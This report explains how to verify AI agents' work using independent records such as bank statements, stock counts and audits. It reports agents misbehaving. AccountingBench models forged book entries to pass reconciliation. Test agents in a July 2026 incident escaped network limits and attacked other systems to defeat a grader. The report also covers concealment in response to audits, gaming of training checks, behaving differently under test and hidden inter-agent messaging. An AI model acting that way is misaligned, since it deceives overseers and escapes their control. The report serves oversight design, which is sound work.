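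AI reviewers are clearly weak at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI judge designs on pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at identifying the flawed note when content had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. It worked better to have a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The best version of this method flagged 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of complete ones. The method needs the transcript, so a hospital has to run it before deleting that record.

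### Records that remain after deletion

A few other records can still expose particular errors once the audio is gone. The first two examples in the table are mistakes that Fox and colleagues found.

| Record | Error it could expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines the pharmacy dispensed | The scribe lists two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor offered a choice of one | A prescription copied from the note repeats its errors |
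| Laboratory and test results | The scribe lists a heart tracing as done when staff still had to book it | It doesn't cover symptoms, history or advice |
| The patient's reading of the note | The scribe invents an examination or omits an allergy | The patient may not read it, or may not understand the medical terms |

Pharmacy and test records usually arrive within days, but they cover only the parts of a visit that led to a drug or a test. The patient may remember much more of the visit. One patient, who could review her AI-written note at home, told Good Morning America that it was incredibly thorough. Patients are well placed to notice a wrong allergy or an examination that never happened, but they may not notice that the AI scribe left out a diagnosis the doctor mentioned in passing.

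The hospital could also keep the audio for a random sample of visits, which NHS England's exception for monitoring appears to allow. The UC Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months. Keeping 1 percent of the recordings would have meant about 75, and the hospital could have deleted the rest on schedule. Physicians rated 5.3 percent of the drafts as containing an error that posed a serious risk if uncorrected. If physicians had corrected none of these errors before signing, the sample would have contained about four such notes on average, with a 98 percent chance of at least one. Finding far fewer would be evidence that the physicians' review worked.

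The hospital should draw the sample after the clinician signs the notes, because a clinician who knew which visits would be audited might read those notes more carefully. In Fox and colleagues' audit, the model calls cost about $530, or 94 cents per note. But their sample of 115 notes only narrowed the error rate to between 20.5 and 36.6 percent, so a sample of 75 would be too small to tell two similar products apart. Auditing a sample also measures the error rate without correcting the other notes.

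### When the result is a judgment

A complete recording of an agent giving advice would show what it advised but not whether the advice was good, so the usual check is to compare the agent with an expert. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that drew on 146,000 patient-doctor conversations and compared AI-drafted replies with real ones. The researchers concluded that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Their comparison measures agreement with doctors, who can be wrong, rather than what happened to the patients.

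Outcomes provide more direct evidence, but they come late and have other possible causes:

| Task | Record of the outcome | When it arrives | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Later visits, tests, hospital admissions | Days to years | The illness passes by itself, or the patient ignores the advice |
| Counselling | Symptom questionnaires, attendance | Weeks to months | Life events, or recovery that would have happened anyway |
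| Negotiation | The signed contract | At signing, though problems with the terms may take years to appear | Market prices, or the other side's need for a deal |
| Hiring recommendation | Performance and length of stay | Months to years | Training, the manager, the team |
| Strategy | Sales, profit, market share | Years | The economy, competitors, poor execution |

The effect of counselling is especially easy to misjudge, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel better two months later even with useless advice. Similarly, the contract from a negotiation proves that the agent agreed to pay $95,000, but not that the seller would have refused $90,000.

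An organization that repeats a task many times can use random assignment to separate the agent's effect from other causes. A clinic could offer the agent's advice to a random half of its consenting patients and its usual service to the rest, then compare the two groups' symptoms. A company deciding whether to enter a new market can't do this, because it makes the decision once.

### The applicant who was turned down

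Hiring has a further problem, because the company never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 similar jobs. An agent recommends 20 of them, the company hires those 20, and after a year 16 are doing well. An 80 percent success rate sounds good, but the agent's contribution is

$$\text{advantage} = 0.80 - r,$$

where $r$ is the share of the 80 rejected applicants who would have done well. If that share is 10 percent, the agent chose brilliantly. If it is 80 percent, the company could have drawn names from a hat. The personnel files would be the same in both cases, and they fit any advantage from −20 to +80 percentage points.

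Waiting doesn't help. A rejected applicant may thrive at a competitor, but in a different job with a different manager. Even if she would have been the company's best hire, its own records will never show it.

To estimate $r$, the company could hire ten rejected applicants at random and have managers rate everyone without knowing whom the agent recommended. The chance that five or more of the ten will do well is only 0.2 percent if $r$ is 10 percent, but over 99 percent if $r$ is 80 percent. Ten people are enough to tell those two values apart, but far too few to distinguish 70 percent from 80. The company would also have to employ ten people it expects to do worse, which may be acceptable in a call center but not in an operating room.

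### Parts of a judgment that can be checked

One reply is that many judgments rest on facts someone can check today. Whether a legal brief makes the best argument is a matter of opinion, but a clerk can look up each case it cites in the court's records, which the agent didn't write, and confirm that the case exists and contains the quoted passage. A lawyer then has to read the decision to judge whether it supports the argument.

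Parts of the other tasks can also be checked against independent records. A university can confirm an applicant's degree. A signed contract shows whether the agent stayed within its price limit, and published accounts can confirm the revenue figures in a strategy paper. If someone keeps the transcript of a counselling session, it shows whether the agent gave a suicidal person a crisis line number. These checks are worth doing because they take little effort and can stop a bad decision before anyone acts on it.

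People may wrongly treat a pass on the checkable parts as a pass for the whole. Fox and colleagues' strict reviewers upheld 32.2 percent of suspected errors in doses and measurements, but only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions and 4.5 percent of suspected cases of a plan or possibility being recorded as definite or done. The researchers attribute much of this gap to how easily a reviewer can settle each kind of claim from the text.

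A legal brief can likewise cite 30 real cases and omit the one that defeats its argument. Looking up the citations confirms that those cases exist, but not that the brief included every relevant one. In court, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to find the missing case, but a job applicant rejected by an AI agent usually never sees the agent's reasoning and so can't point out what it left out.

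## Which agent tasks leave an independent record

AI scribes and bookkeeping agents both produce text. A bank keeps its own record of the payments a bookkeeping agent makes, but often there is no recording of the patient to check a scribe's note against. The table compares all nine cases by what independent record they leave, if any. No AI agent ran the nuclear plants or the aircraft, so in those rows the plant's operator and the flight computers take the agent's place.

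| Case | Measurement | Writer | Cost | Check delay | Coverage | Tolerance | Could the agent influence the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and robot benchmarks | Final state of a database or simulated room | Separate test program | One test per task | End of the run | Changes the test looks for | None for databases, a set distance for objects | No |
| Nuclear plants | Mass of uranium and plutonium | Operator's staff and inspectors | Shutdowns, inspectors on site | One to six months at THORP | Transfers past a measuring point | ±0.45% at THORP | The operator's figures, yes; the inspectors', no |
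| Bookkeeping | Cash in the account | Bank | Almost nothing | Days to a month | Payments through the account | Zero after timing differences | Yes, by changing its own books |
| Shops | Stock on the shelf | Person or camera | Staff time | One to ten weeks in the example | Goods, but not prices or promises | Zero to two units in the example | Yes, if it can enter stock corrections |
| Aircraft | Angle of attack, airspeed | Two or more sensors | Extra sensors and upkeep | Almost none, if the sensors disagree | The whole flight | A set distance between readings | Yes, by rejecting a correct reading |
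| Grids and industrial plants | Flows and voltages | Meters | Spare meters, an up-to-date model | Until the next readings | Quantities with spare measurements | Set by the false-alarm rate | Yes, if it builds or feeds the model |
| Driverless cars | Passes of stopped school buses | School district's cameras | Nothing extra | Days to weeks | One district's buses | None | No |
| Laboratories | Diffraction pattern of a powder | Diffractometer | Eight minutes per scan | Minutes for the scan, two years for the corrected verdict | Every sample, but not always its atomic order | Closeness of the fit | Yes, because the lab's software gave the verdict |
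| Medical notes | What people said | Audio recorder | About $1 per note for an AI audit, plus the privacy risk | Must come before deletion | Speech, but not what the doctor saw | Depends on the reviewer | No, if the scribe can't edit the audio |

In most of the rows with a "yes", the agent could leave the reading alone and change what people compared it with, so protecting the instrument is not enough. The models in AccountingBench didn't alter the bank statements, but they invented entries in their own books. A shop's agent can make its records match a stock count by recording missing goods as damaged, and an agent that feeds data to a digital twin can change the value the twin predicts.

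The bank statement and the bus footage cost the least because someone was already keeping them for another purpose. The plutonium balance is expensive and slow. The IAEA's balance period is usually a year, according to FDD (2017), a US policy institute.

Tolerance depends partly on whether people can count the thing, like cartons of oat milk, or have to measure it, like water in a pipe.

### Four classes of task

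The cases suggest four classes, which differ in who writes the record and when it arrives:

- *Metered tasks* change a quantity that someone can measure or count, such as the stock on a shelf or the flow in a pipe. If a reading looks wrong, someone can often take another.
- *Counterparty tasks* involve a bank, a supplier, a customer or another outsider who keeps a record for their own reasons. Nobody can measure a past event again, but the outsider usually has no reason to cover for the agent.
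- *Late-outcome tasks* have results that appear weeks or years later, or that have many other possible causes.
- *Text-only tasks* leave little except what the agent wrote.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when delegating it to an agent. One is verifiability, which is how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome. Another is subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference. A subjective task can still leave a result that anyone can inspect, such as a logo, which people can look at as soon as the agent has finished it. Some factual outcomes can't be checked at all, because nobody will ever observe, for example, whether a rejected applicant would have done well.

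An agent's department is a poor guide to which class its tasks belong to. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* catalogs 200 company agents, including 69 in finance and 24 in procurement. Agents in these two departments often deal with banks and suppliers, so many of their tasks have a counterparty. But one finance agent matches invoices between companies in the same group. If the same agent, or copies of it, kept both companies' books, neither company's records would be an independent check on the other's. Another finance agent prepares journal entries, including accruals and adjustments, which often have no outside document supporting them.

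### Where common tasks belong

The next table places each task by the best evidence of whether the agent did what it reported.

| Class | Task | Best independent record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered | Stock control | Shelf count | Whether the stock will sell |
| Metered | Building control | Thermometers, energy meter | Whether people are comfortable |
| Metered | Operating pumps and valves | Flow meters | Why a flow changed |
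| Metered | Chemical synthesis | Diffraction scan, elemental analysis | Sometimes, how the atoms are arranged |
| Metered | Software deployment | Test from outside the system | Whether the software meets users' needs |
| Counterparty | Payments | Bank statement | Whether the company owed the money |
| Counterparty | Purchasing | Invoice, delivery note | Whether the company needed the goods |
| Counterparty | Deliveries | Customer's confirmation | Who damaged a broken item |
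| Counterparty | Refunds | Bank or card record | Whether the customer was entitled to one |
| Counterparty | Driving | Police reports, insurance claims, bus cameras | Why the car acted as it did |
| Counterparty | Tax returns | Reports from employers and other payers | Income that nobody else reports |
| Late-outcome | Hiring recommendations | Performance reviews | How rejected applicants would have done |
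| Late-outcome | Customer advice | Later results and complaints | What would have happened without the advice |
| Late-outcome | Contract negotiation | Signed contract | Whether a better deal was possible |
| Late-outcome | Business strategy | Later accounts | How much the strategy contributed |
| Text-only | Medical notes, after the audio is gone | Pharmacy and test records, for some details | Most of what the patient said |
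| Text-only | Maintenance inspections that find no fault | Second inspection | What the agent examined the first time |
| Text-only | Document reviews | Separate log of the files the agent opened | Whether it overlooked a problem in them |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Building control could also be a counterparty task, because the utility reads the energy meter for billing. Synthesis counts as metered because a chemist can measure the powder again, although the dispute over A-Lab shows that people can agree on the scan and still disagree about the compound.

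Software deployment leaves an independent record only if the measurement comes from outside the server. The server's own log may come from software that the agent installed or configured, and a log of successful operations can miss what the user sees. *LiveUIBench* (2026) tested 17 models on 500 tasks each, checking both the background services and what the application showed its user. Among cases with both kinds of evidence, more passed the service checks and failed the visible ones than the reverse. A company can test a new booking page by having a separate program make a booking through it and look for the confirmation.

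Whether a maintenance inspection leaves an independent record depends on what the agent finds. If it reports a worn belt and a mechanic replaces the belt, the old belt and the invoice for the new one remain as evidence. If it reports that everything is fine, nothing changes, and the report would be the same whether or not the agent examined the belt. A dated photograph would show that a camera was in the room, but only a second inspection or a later breakdown can reveal a missed fault, and the fault behind a breakdown may have developed after the inspection.

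For some tasks, whether an independent record exists depends on time or place. A medical note has a good independent record until the audio is deleted, which happens within 14 days at Kaiser Permanente. Illegal passes of school buses are easy to check in Austin, where buses have cameras, but in a city without them the car's operator may have the only recording. Crashes leave police reports and insurance claims in both cities.

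Customer advice is the most varied entry in the table. If an agent tells a customer to restart a phone, the customer knows within minutes whether that worked. If it recommends a pension plan, the result may take thirty years and depend mostly on the stock market. The telecom tasks in tau2-bench, where agents rarely falsely claimed success, give results quickly, so their low rate of false claims is little evidence about pension advice.

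### Why the class depends on the question

One task can fall into any of the four classes, depending on what the owner wants to know. Shortly after Andon Market opened, a New York Times reporter found two boxes of a knockoff Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and a great many candles there, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Suppose the owner asks about the candles.

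The card statement shows whether Luna, the agent that runs the shop, paid for the candles, and a count shows how many are in the shop. It is much harder to judge whether Luna should have bought so many. If they are still there in six months, the order may have been a mistake, but the shop also had no sign outside, nothing in its front windows and no price tags, any of which could have hurt sales. The only evidence of why Luna chose candles is what it wrote at the time or writes when asked.

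Similarly, there is no record to compare a forecast with when it is made. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna expected to turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September the shop's sales were far below the cost of running the model, so the forecast was wrong, but the owner had already paid for months of Luna's decisions.

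Bus cameras in Austin clearly recorded a Waymo car passing a stopped bus on 12 January, but they didn't record a remote assistant wrongly telling the car it could ignore the bus. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later, in which a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. The footage alone can't show whether the two incidents had the same cause.

An agent can reach the correct final state without following the required procedure. Advani cites Cao and colleagues (2026), who found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of the runs scored as successes on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. For example, an agent might issue the right refund but skip a check that company policy requires. The database would be correct, but the next time the agent skipped the check, it might refund a customer who wasn't entitled to one. Cao and colleagues relied on AI judges for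 part of this assessment, so the rates are less certain than a database comparison would be.

The gap between measurement and purpose matters more when companies reward agents for scoring well on the measurement. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying it. They expect the cost of automation to fall much faster than the cost of verification, because verification takes human time. Companies would have an incentive to deploy agents whose work nobody can afford to check, and some of that work would meet its measurable targets without serving its purpose.

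This is an economic model, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Sorting tasks by the cost of checking them also ignores who can influence the check. Bookkeeping would be classed as safe because bank reconciliation is cheap, yet the models in AccountingBench repeatedly passed reconciliation with false entries.

### Physical tasks and office tasks

In the placement table, most of the metered tasks are physical, and the text-only tasks all end in a written report. This partly supports a rule that physical tasks are checkable and office tasks are not, but there are clear exceptions in both directions.

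Reporting income to the tax authorities is pure paperwork, but in the US, employers and some other payers send their own figures to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which compares them with the taxpayer's return. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports IRS estimates that, from 2014 to 2016, taxpayers misreported about 1 percent of income with substantial third-party reporting and about 55 percent of income with little or none. An agent that prepares tax returns would be easy to check on wages and hard to check on a plumber's cash jobs, although it does the same office work for both.

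The comparison doesn't prove that outside records caused all of the difference. Much of the income without such records belongs to sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses alone and may make more honest mistakes because their accounts are more complicated than a wage slip. The higher figure is also less certain, because auditors struggle without outside records too. To allow for what auditors miss, the IRS raised its estimate of the yearly tax lost on sole proprietors' income from $34 billion to $80 billion. But the difference was large even in what auditors found. They concluded that about 65 percent of sole proprietors had underreported their business income, by an average of about $13,500.

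The exception among physical tasks is the servicing of a level gauge at THORP, the plant where dissolved nuclear fuel leaked unnoticed for months. The gauge did produce readings, but according to the Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), a US bulletin on the inquiry, they were within the normal range when a camera found the pool of fuel. Investigators believed that earlier maintenance had accidentally left the gauge's air flow too low, which made it show far less liquid than there was.

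If the investigators were right, the maintenance error was hidden because the workers had wrongly set the gauge that should have revealed it. The gauge's alarms did not help either. Operators investigated only two of the more than 100 spurious alarms it produced between July 2004 and March 2005. An agent that services sensors could make the same mistake and truthfully report a normal reading afterward. To check its work, someone would have to compare the gauge with a known level of liquid or with a second instrument the agent had not serviced.

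## Designing a deployment around the available checks

Before deploying an agent, a company can work out which checks are available and give the agent only as much authority as they support. That takes six steps:

1. List the actions that could cost money, hurt someone or prove hard to undo.
2. Name a second writer for each action.
3. Measure how often the second writer's record is wrong.
4. Set the tolerance.
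5. Decide who investigates a difference, and by when.
6. Limit the agent's authority by what could go wrong before the check arrives.

Take a company whose purchasing agent places 200 orders a day, averaging $400 each. One percent have the wrong product, quantity or price.

### From a list of actions to a tolerance

The list should cover more than orders, because this agent can also change the bank account on file for a supplier. It rarely does, but one false change could misdirect every later payment to that supplier. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and regularly reconciling against that writer's record.

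| Action | Second writer | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Places an order | Supplier | Order confirmation, sent to an archive the agent can't edit |
| Approves an invoice | Warehouse worker | Count of what arrived |
| Changes a supplier's bank details | Supplier | Call to a phone number already on file |
| Decides not to reorder | Warehouse worker | Shelf count |

The last row is easy to forget, because a decision not to order produces no confirmation or invoice.

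A confirmation doesn't show whether the company needed the goods, so a program also has to compare it with a price list and a maximum stock level set by staff.

To measure the error in the warehouse counts, a second person recounts 300 deliveries without seeing the original figures. Suppose six pairs of counts differ, each by one carton. Either count could be wrong, so about 1 percent of single counts are off, or two a day at 200 deliveries a day. With a tolerance of zero, miscounts would cause about as many alarms as wrong orders do. A tolerance of one carton removes those false alarms but also hides any shortage of one carton, so staff should recount expensive goods rather than allow a tolerance. The tolerance can be zero for the quantities on order confirmations, because nobody has to measure them.

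The investigator should have the power to stop the agent, and their pay or reputation shouldn't depend on the agent doing well. At THORP, staff explained away a large discrepancy and the plant kept running. A rule written in advance makes it harder to dismiss a discrepancy this way. For example, the company could suspend purchases from a supplier if a difference of more than $1,000 is still unexplained after one working day. If the record needed to explain a difference is missing, Zhao and colleagues advise reporting "undecidable" and naming that record, so that the company can keep it next time.

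A program should compare the agent's record with the outside ledger, because giving someone both may not be enough. In the main set of runs by Dai and colleagues, giving AI readers the ledger along with the agent's record changed how often they correctly named the fault by two percentage points or less. The readers also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on anything besides the agent's own words.

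### What can go wrong before the check arrives

The value of wrong orders that nobody has discovered just before a check is

$$\text{exposure} = \text{orders per day} \times \text{share wrong} \times \text{average value} \times \text{check delay in days}.$$

With a check after one day, the estimated loss is 200 × 0.01 × $400 × 1 = $800. With a monthly count, it is about $24,000. The company may lose less than this, since suppliers take some goods back.

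The delay starts when the agent places the order, so counting stock every day doesn't give a one-day check. If goods take three days to arrive, the count finds a wrong order after about four days, and the exposure is $3,200. Confirmations usually arrive before the goods, so comparing them every evening comes much closer to a one-day check.

Suppose that 20 of the day's orders are for more than $1,000 and average $2,200, while the other 180 average $200. The company could require a person to approve the large orders. It could also have suppliers deliver them in four equal parts, with someone checking the first part before the supplier sends the next. If the person approving orders catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, the exposures are:

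| Arrangement | Undiscovered wrong orders just before the check |
|---|---|
| Monthly count | $24,000 |
| Monthly count, with approval of large orders | $13,440 |
| Weekly count | $5,600 |
| Daily check | $800 |
| Daily check, with staged delivery of large orders | $470 |
| Daily check, with approval of large orders | $448 |

Here a faster check helps much more than an approval step. An agent can also get around a limit on single orders by splitting one $3,000 order into four of $750 each. The company can prevent this by applying the limit to each supplier's daily total.

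All these figures assume a steady error rate of 1 percent. A bad software update could make every order wrong, at a cost of $80,000 a day, or $2.4 million before a monthly count. To limit that loss, the company needs a daily spending cap:

$$\text{daily cap} = \frac{\text{largest loss the company can bear}}{\text{check delay in days}}$$

A company that can bear a loss of $100,000 could let the agent spend $100,000 a day with a one-day check, which is more than the agent normally needs. With a monthly count, the cap would be $3,333 a day, or about eight orders.

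The cap doesn't help with actions that nobody can reverse. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger controls where the stakes are high, the action is irreversible or the agent has broad powers. It lists financial transfers as irreversible. So when bank details change, the phone call has to come before the first payment.

Nobody can carefully approve 200 orders a day one at a time. Zhao and colleagues suggest approving a defined batch instead, such as a list of products and quantities from one supplier, because separate approvals may encourage people to trust the software without checking the orders.

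### Checking a sample

If checking every order costs too much, the company can check some at random. When a share $b$ of orders is bad, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one bad order is

$$1 - (1-b)^n.$$

For $b$ = 1 percent, 299 random checks give a 95 percent chance. This is the same calculation as for Starbucks' inventory app, and the number needed rises quickly as errors become rarer:

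| Share of orders that are bad | Random checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the checker fails to recognize one bad order in five, the 299 becomes 373.

At 20 random checks a day, 299 checks take 15 days. In that time the agent places about 30 wrong orders, worth $12,000 in total, and the sample includes about three of them. A 10 percent sample also has only a 10 percent chance of including a single disastrous order, so the company should check every large order and sample the rest. Auditors sometimes get a similar effect by sampling dollars instead of orders, which makes a $2,200 order eleven times as likely to be chosen as a $200 one.

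### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a program screens all 200 orders and a clerk has time to investigate ten alarms a day. The company can choose between two settings:

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong orders flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Share of correct orders flagged | 10% | 2% |
| Alarms per day | 21.6 | 5.4 |
| Alarms the clerk can investigate | 10 | 5.4 |
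| Wrong orders found per day | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The sensitive setting flags more wrong orders, but the clerk finds fewer of them because he spends most of the day checking correct ones. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) makes a similar argument about regulators: partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, and when human reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

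Each false alarm may also delay a correct order, and people stop investigating when they see too many, as happened with the level gauge at THORP. If the agent improves until only 0.1 percent of orders are wrong, even the less sensitive setting will produce about 28 false alarms for every real one. The company should then adjust the screening or switch to random samples.

### When more audits lead to better concealment

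Checking more often won't stop an agent from making honest mistakes, but an agent that breaks rules to reach a goal might respond to audits. Gans and Holden (2026) analyze how in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In their economic model, an agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one, and how much to conceal a violation. The provider, which trains the agent, commits to auditing at random and sets the size of the penalties in the agent's training objective. The agent knows the true odds of an audit.

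More auditing deters some violations in this model, but an agent that still violates the rules conceals more. The share of remaining violations that auditors catch can therefore fall. Suppose auditors check 10 percent of actions, and the evidence survives in 80 of 100 violations. They catch eight on average. If they double the audits, violations might fall to 60, with evidence surviving in only 30 percent of them, and the auditors would catch 3.6. The number caught has fallen by more than half, while violations have fallen by 40 percent. (These numbers are made up to illustrate the result.)

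In simplified form, an audit probability $p$ deters a violation if

$$p \ge \frac{g}{qF},$$

where $g$ is the agent's gain after the cost of concealment, $q$ is the chance that evidence survives for an audit to find, and $F$ is the penalty. If the gain is 1, the penalty 100 and the chance of survival one half, auditing 2 percent of actions is enough. The inequality has to hold for every method of concealment open to the agent. If one of them can erase the evidence at a cost below the gain, $q$ is zero and no penalty or audit rate will deter every agent.

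Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn in advance which actions will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. If agents can erase evidence, the provider has to make concealment harder or make violations less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping.

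They apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorized means, but they expected a check on how they had done so and kept attacking other systems to find a way to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. It also gave no credit for stopping, and a disqualified agent could lose only its credit for the task, so in their model an unauthorized attempt was never worse for the agent than giving up.

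The results are theoretical and don't show how often real agents conceal anything. Gans and Holden also caution that a nominal penalty need not change which action an agent prefers. A company that buys its purchasing agent usually can't set penalties in training, but it can decide where to store the evidence and when to draw the sample. It should draw the sample after the agent has placed the orders, using a program the agent can't read. It should also accept "I couldn't find this product within the price limit" as a finished task.

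### Keeping the instruments out of the agent's reach

To prevent anything like the forced balances in AccountingBench, the company shouldn't let the purchasing agent edit the supplier archive, the price list, the stock limits, the tolerance or the sampling program, or recalibrate the warehouse scale. Using a different vendor for the checking program reduces the risk that a single fault, such as a bad update, will affect both the agent and the check.

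Some outside parties already keep records that a company can compare with its own. In one set of Dai and colleagues' runs, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' own ledger exactly. A company that can get such copies has an outside record of what its agent sent to the model and what the model returned, but not of what arrived at the warehouse.

Physical records are especially useful when several agents share a job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no single log in such a system contains all the reasoning behind a decision, and warns that monitoring agents' reasoning and messages may push them to communicate in hidden ways. If one agent chooses the products, another negotiates and a third pays, the company can still find out what it received by counting the delivered goods, without interpreting the agents' messages.

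### When a check becomes a training target

Using a good check as a reward in training can improve the agent, but it makes the check weaker evidence of the agent's performance. Training encourages whatever raises the score, including errors the check can't detect.

Suppose the purchasing agent makes an average of two wrong orders a day and the check catches 1.8 of them. After the agent is trained against that check, the check catches only 0.2 a day, which looks like an 89 percent improvement. But if the wrong orders it misses have risen from 0.2 to 1.0 a day, the total has fallen only from 2.0 to 1.2, or 40 percent. Detecting the difference requires a second check that was not used in training, such as a monthly audit in which a person compares randomly chosen orders with what the warehouse used.

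*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits curb the gaming of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The experiments took place in a computational sandbox, mostly with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial agents. The July incident involved far more capable agents, but it is a single case with several causes.

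The second check is useful only while its results stay out of training. If the provider keeps whichever version of the agent scores best on the monthly audit, the audit gradually becomes a target too, and the company needs a new audit.

### Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars show what can happen when the party being tested knows what the test looks like. The cars passed emissions tests that regulators ran in a laboratory, with each car on rollers following a fixed sequence of speeds.

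In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the other cars' excess emissions on road driving in general.

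Volkswagen blamed the difference on technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulators then tested again and still found excess emissions. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognized the laboratory test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the first had gone on sale about six years earlier.

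The laboratory's instruments accurately measured what the cars emitted during a test, but the regulators wanted to know what the cars emitted in use. More precise equipment or more frequent laboratory tests would still not have measured emissions in use.

A benchmark before deployment, or a practice order to an invented supplier, is the purchasing agent's equivalent of the laboratory test. Both are useful for finding incompetence, but an agent that can recognize them might behave differently, so the company should audit a sample of real orders to real suppliers. The road tests also needed no cooperation from Volkswagen, just as the bus cameras in Austin needed none from Waymo.

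### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during operation. For remote biometric identification, the Act also specifies minimum log contents, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results.

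Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Companies that use these systems must also keep logs for at least six months and tell affected workers and their representatives if they use one in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

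None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

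Many agents will fall outside these rules. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives high-risk examples such as software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. An agent that orders oat milk would ordinarily not count as high-risk, however much it spends.

Article 12 also doesn't say who should write the log, or require an independent record to compare it with. A company could apparently meet the duty with a log written by the agent's own software, though nobody could tell from that log alone whether it was complete. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls also miss failures in how people delegate and oversee work.

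Technical standards may fill in some of this, but they are late. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), as updated that month. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for some tasks. If a company judges new employees after a year, the log of why an agent recommended them may be gone before anyone knows how well they performed.

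### Costs to privacy and workers

A check is worth paying for if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to check an order, at a cost of $6, and always catches a wrong one. If 1 percent of orders are wrong and a wrong order loses its full value, the check breaks even on a $600 order ($6 / 0.01). Checking a typical $200 order would cost three times what it saves, while checking a $2,200 order would save $22 on average for the same $6. If suppliers refund half the value of wrong orders, the break-even point rises to $1,200. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

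The calculation leaves out people who don't benefit from the check. A camera over the loading dock would film every driver and warehouse worker all day to catch two wrong orders. A floor scale could detect many of the same shortages without recording anyone. If only a camera will work, the company can point it at the pallet and save still images of the goods.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer record only the fields needed for the decision, with limits on access and storage time. For the purchasing agent, those fields are the product, quantity, price, time and order number. The company may need to know who made a count to ask about a discrepancy, but it can store the name separately and delete it once the month's accounts are settled.

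Managers may later want to use the same records to rate the workers. That would be unfair to people who agreed to a check on software, and it could spoil the measurement. A warehouse worker who fears blame for a shortage has a reason to write down the expected number instead of the actual count. The company should rule out this use in advance, in an agreement with the workers or their representatives. It should also pay for the time the counts take instead of adding them to a full shift.

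### When no check exists

For some tasks, mostly those that involve only text, the company can't identify any person or instrument besides the agent that records what happened. The cheapest remedy is often to arrange for such a record before the agent starts. For example, a clinic can keep the audio of some visits. A landlord can have a person repeat one in twenty of an agent's building inspections without telling the agent which ones.

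If even that is impossible, the company can check the agent's factual claims. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes tools from NIST, the US standards agency, that compare each claim with a set of documents chosen by people. The tools test whether the source supports the claim, whether the agent left out part of what the source says, and whether the source is strong enough evidence. This can expose an invented citation, but it is weaker than a second writer because a language model makes the judgment and the documents can't show what happened in a consultation or a boiler room.

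The agent should have less authority when fewer checks are available. It can draft a letter, suggest a diagnosis or list candidates, while a person who has seen the patient or read the applications makes the decision. A person's approval adds little if they know about the events only from the agent's account. If a mistake would also be serious and irreversible, the company should give the task to a person instead.

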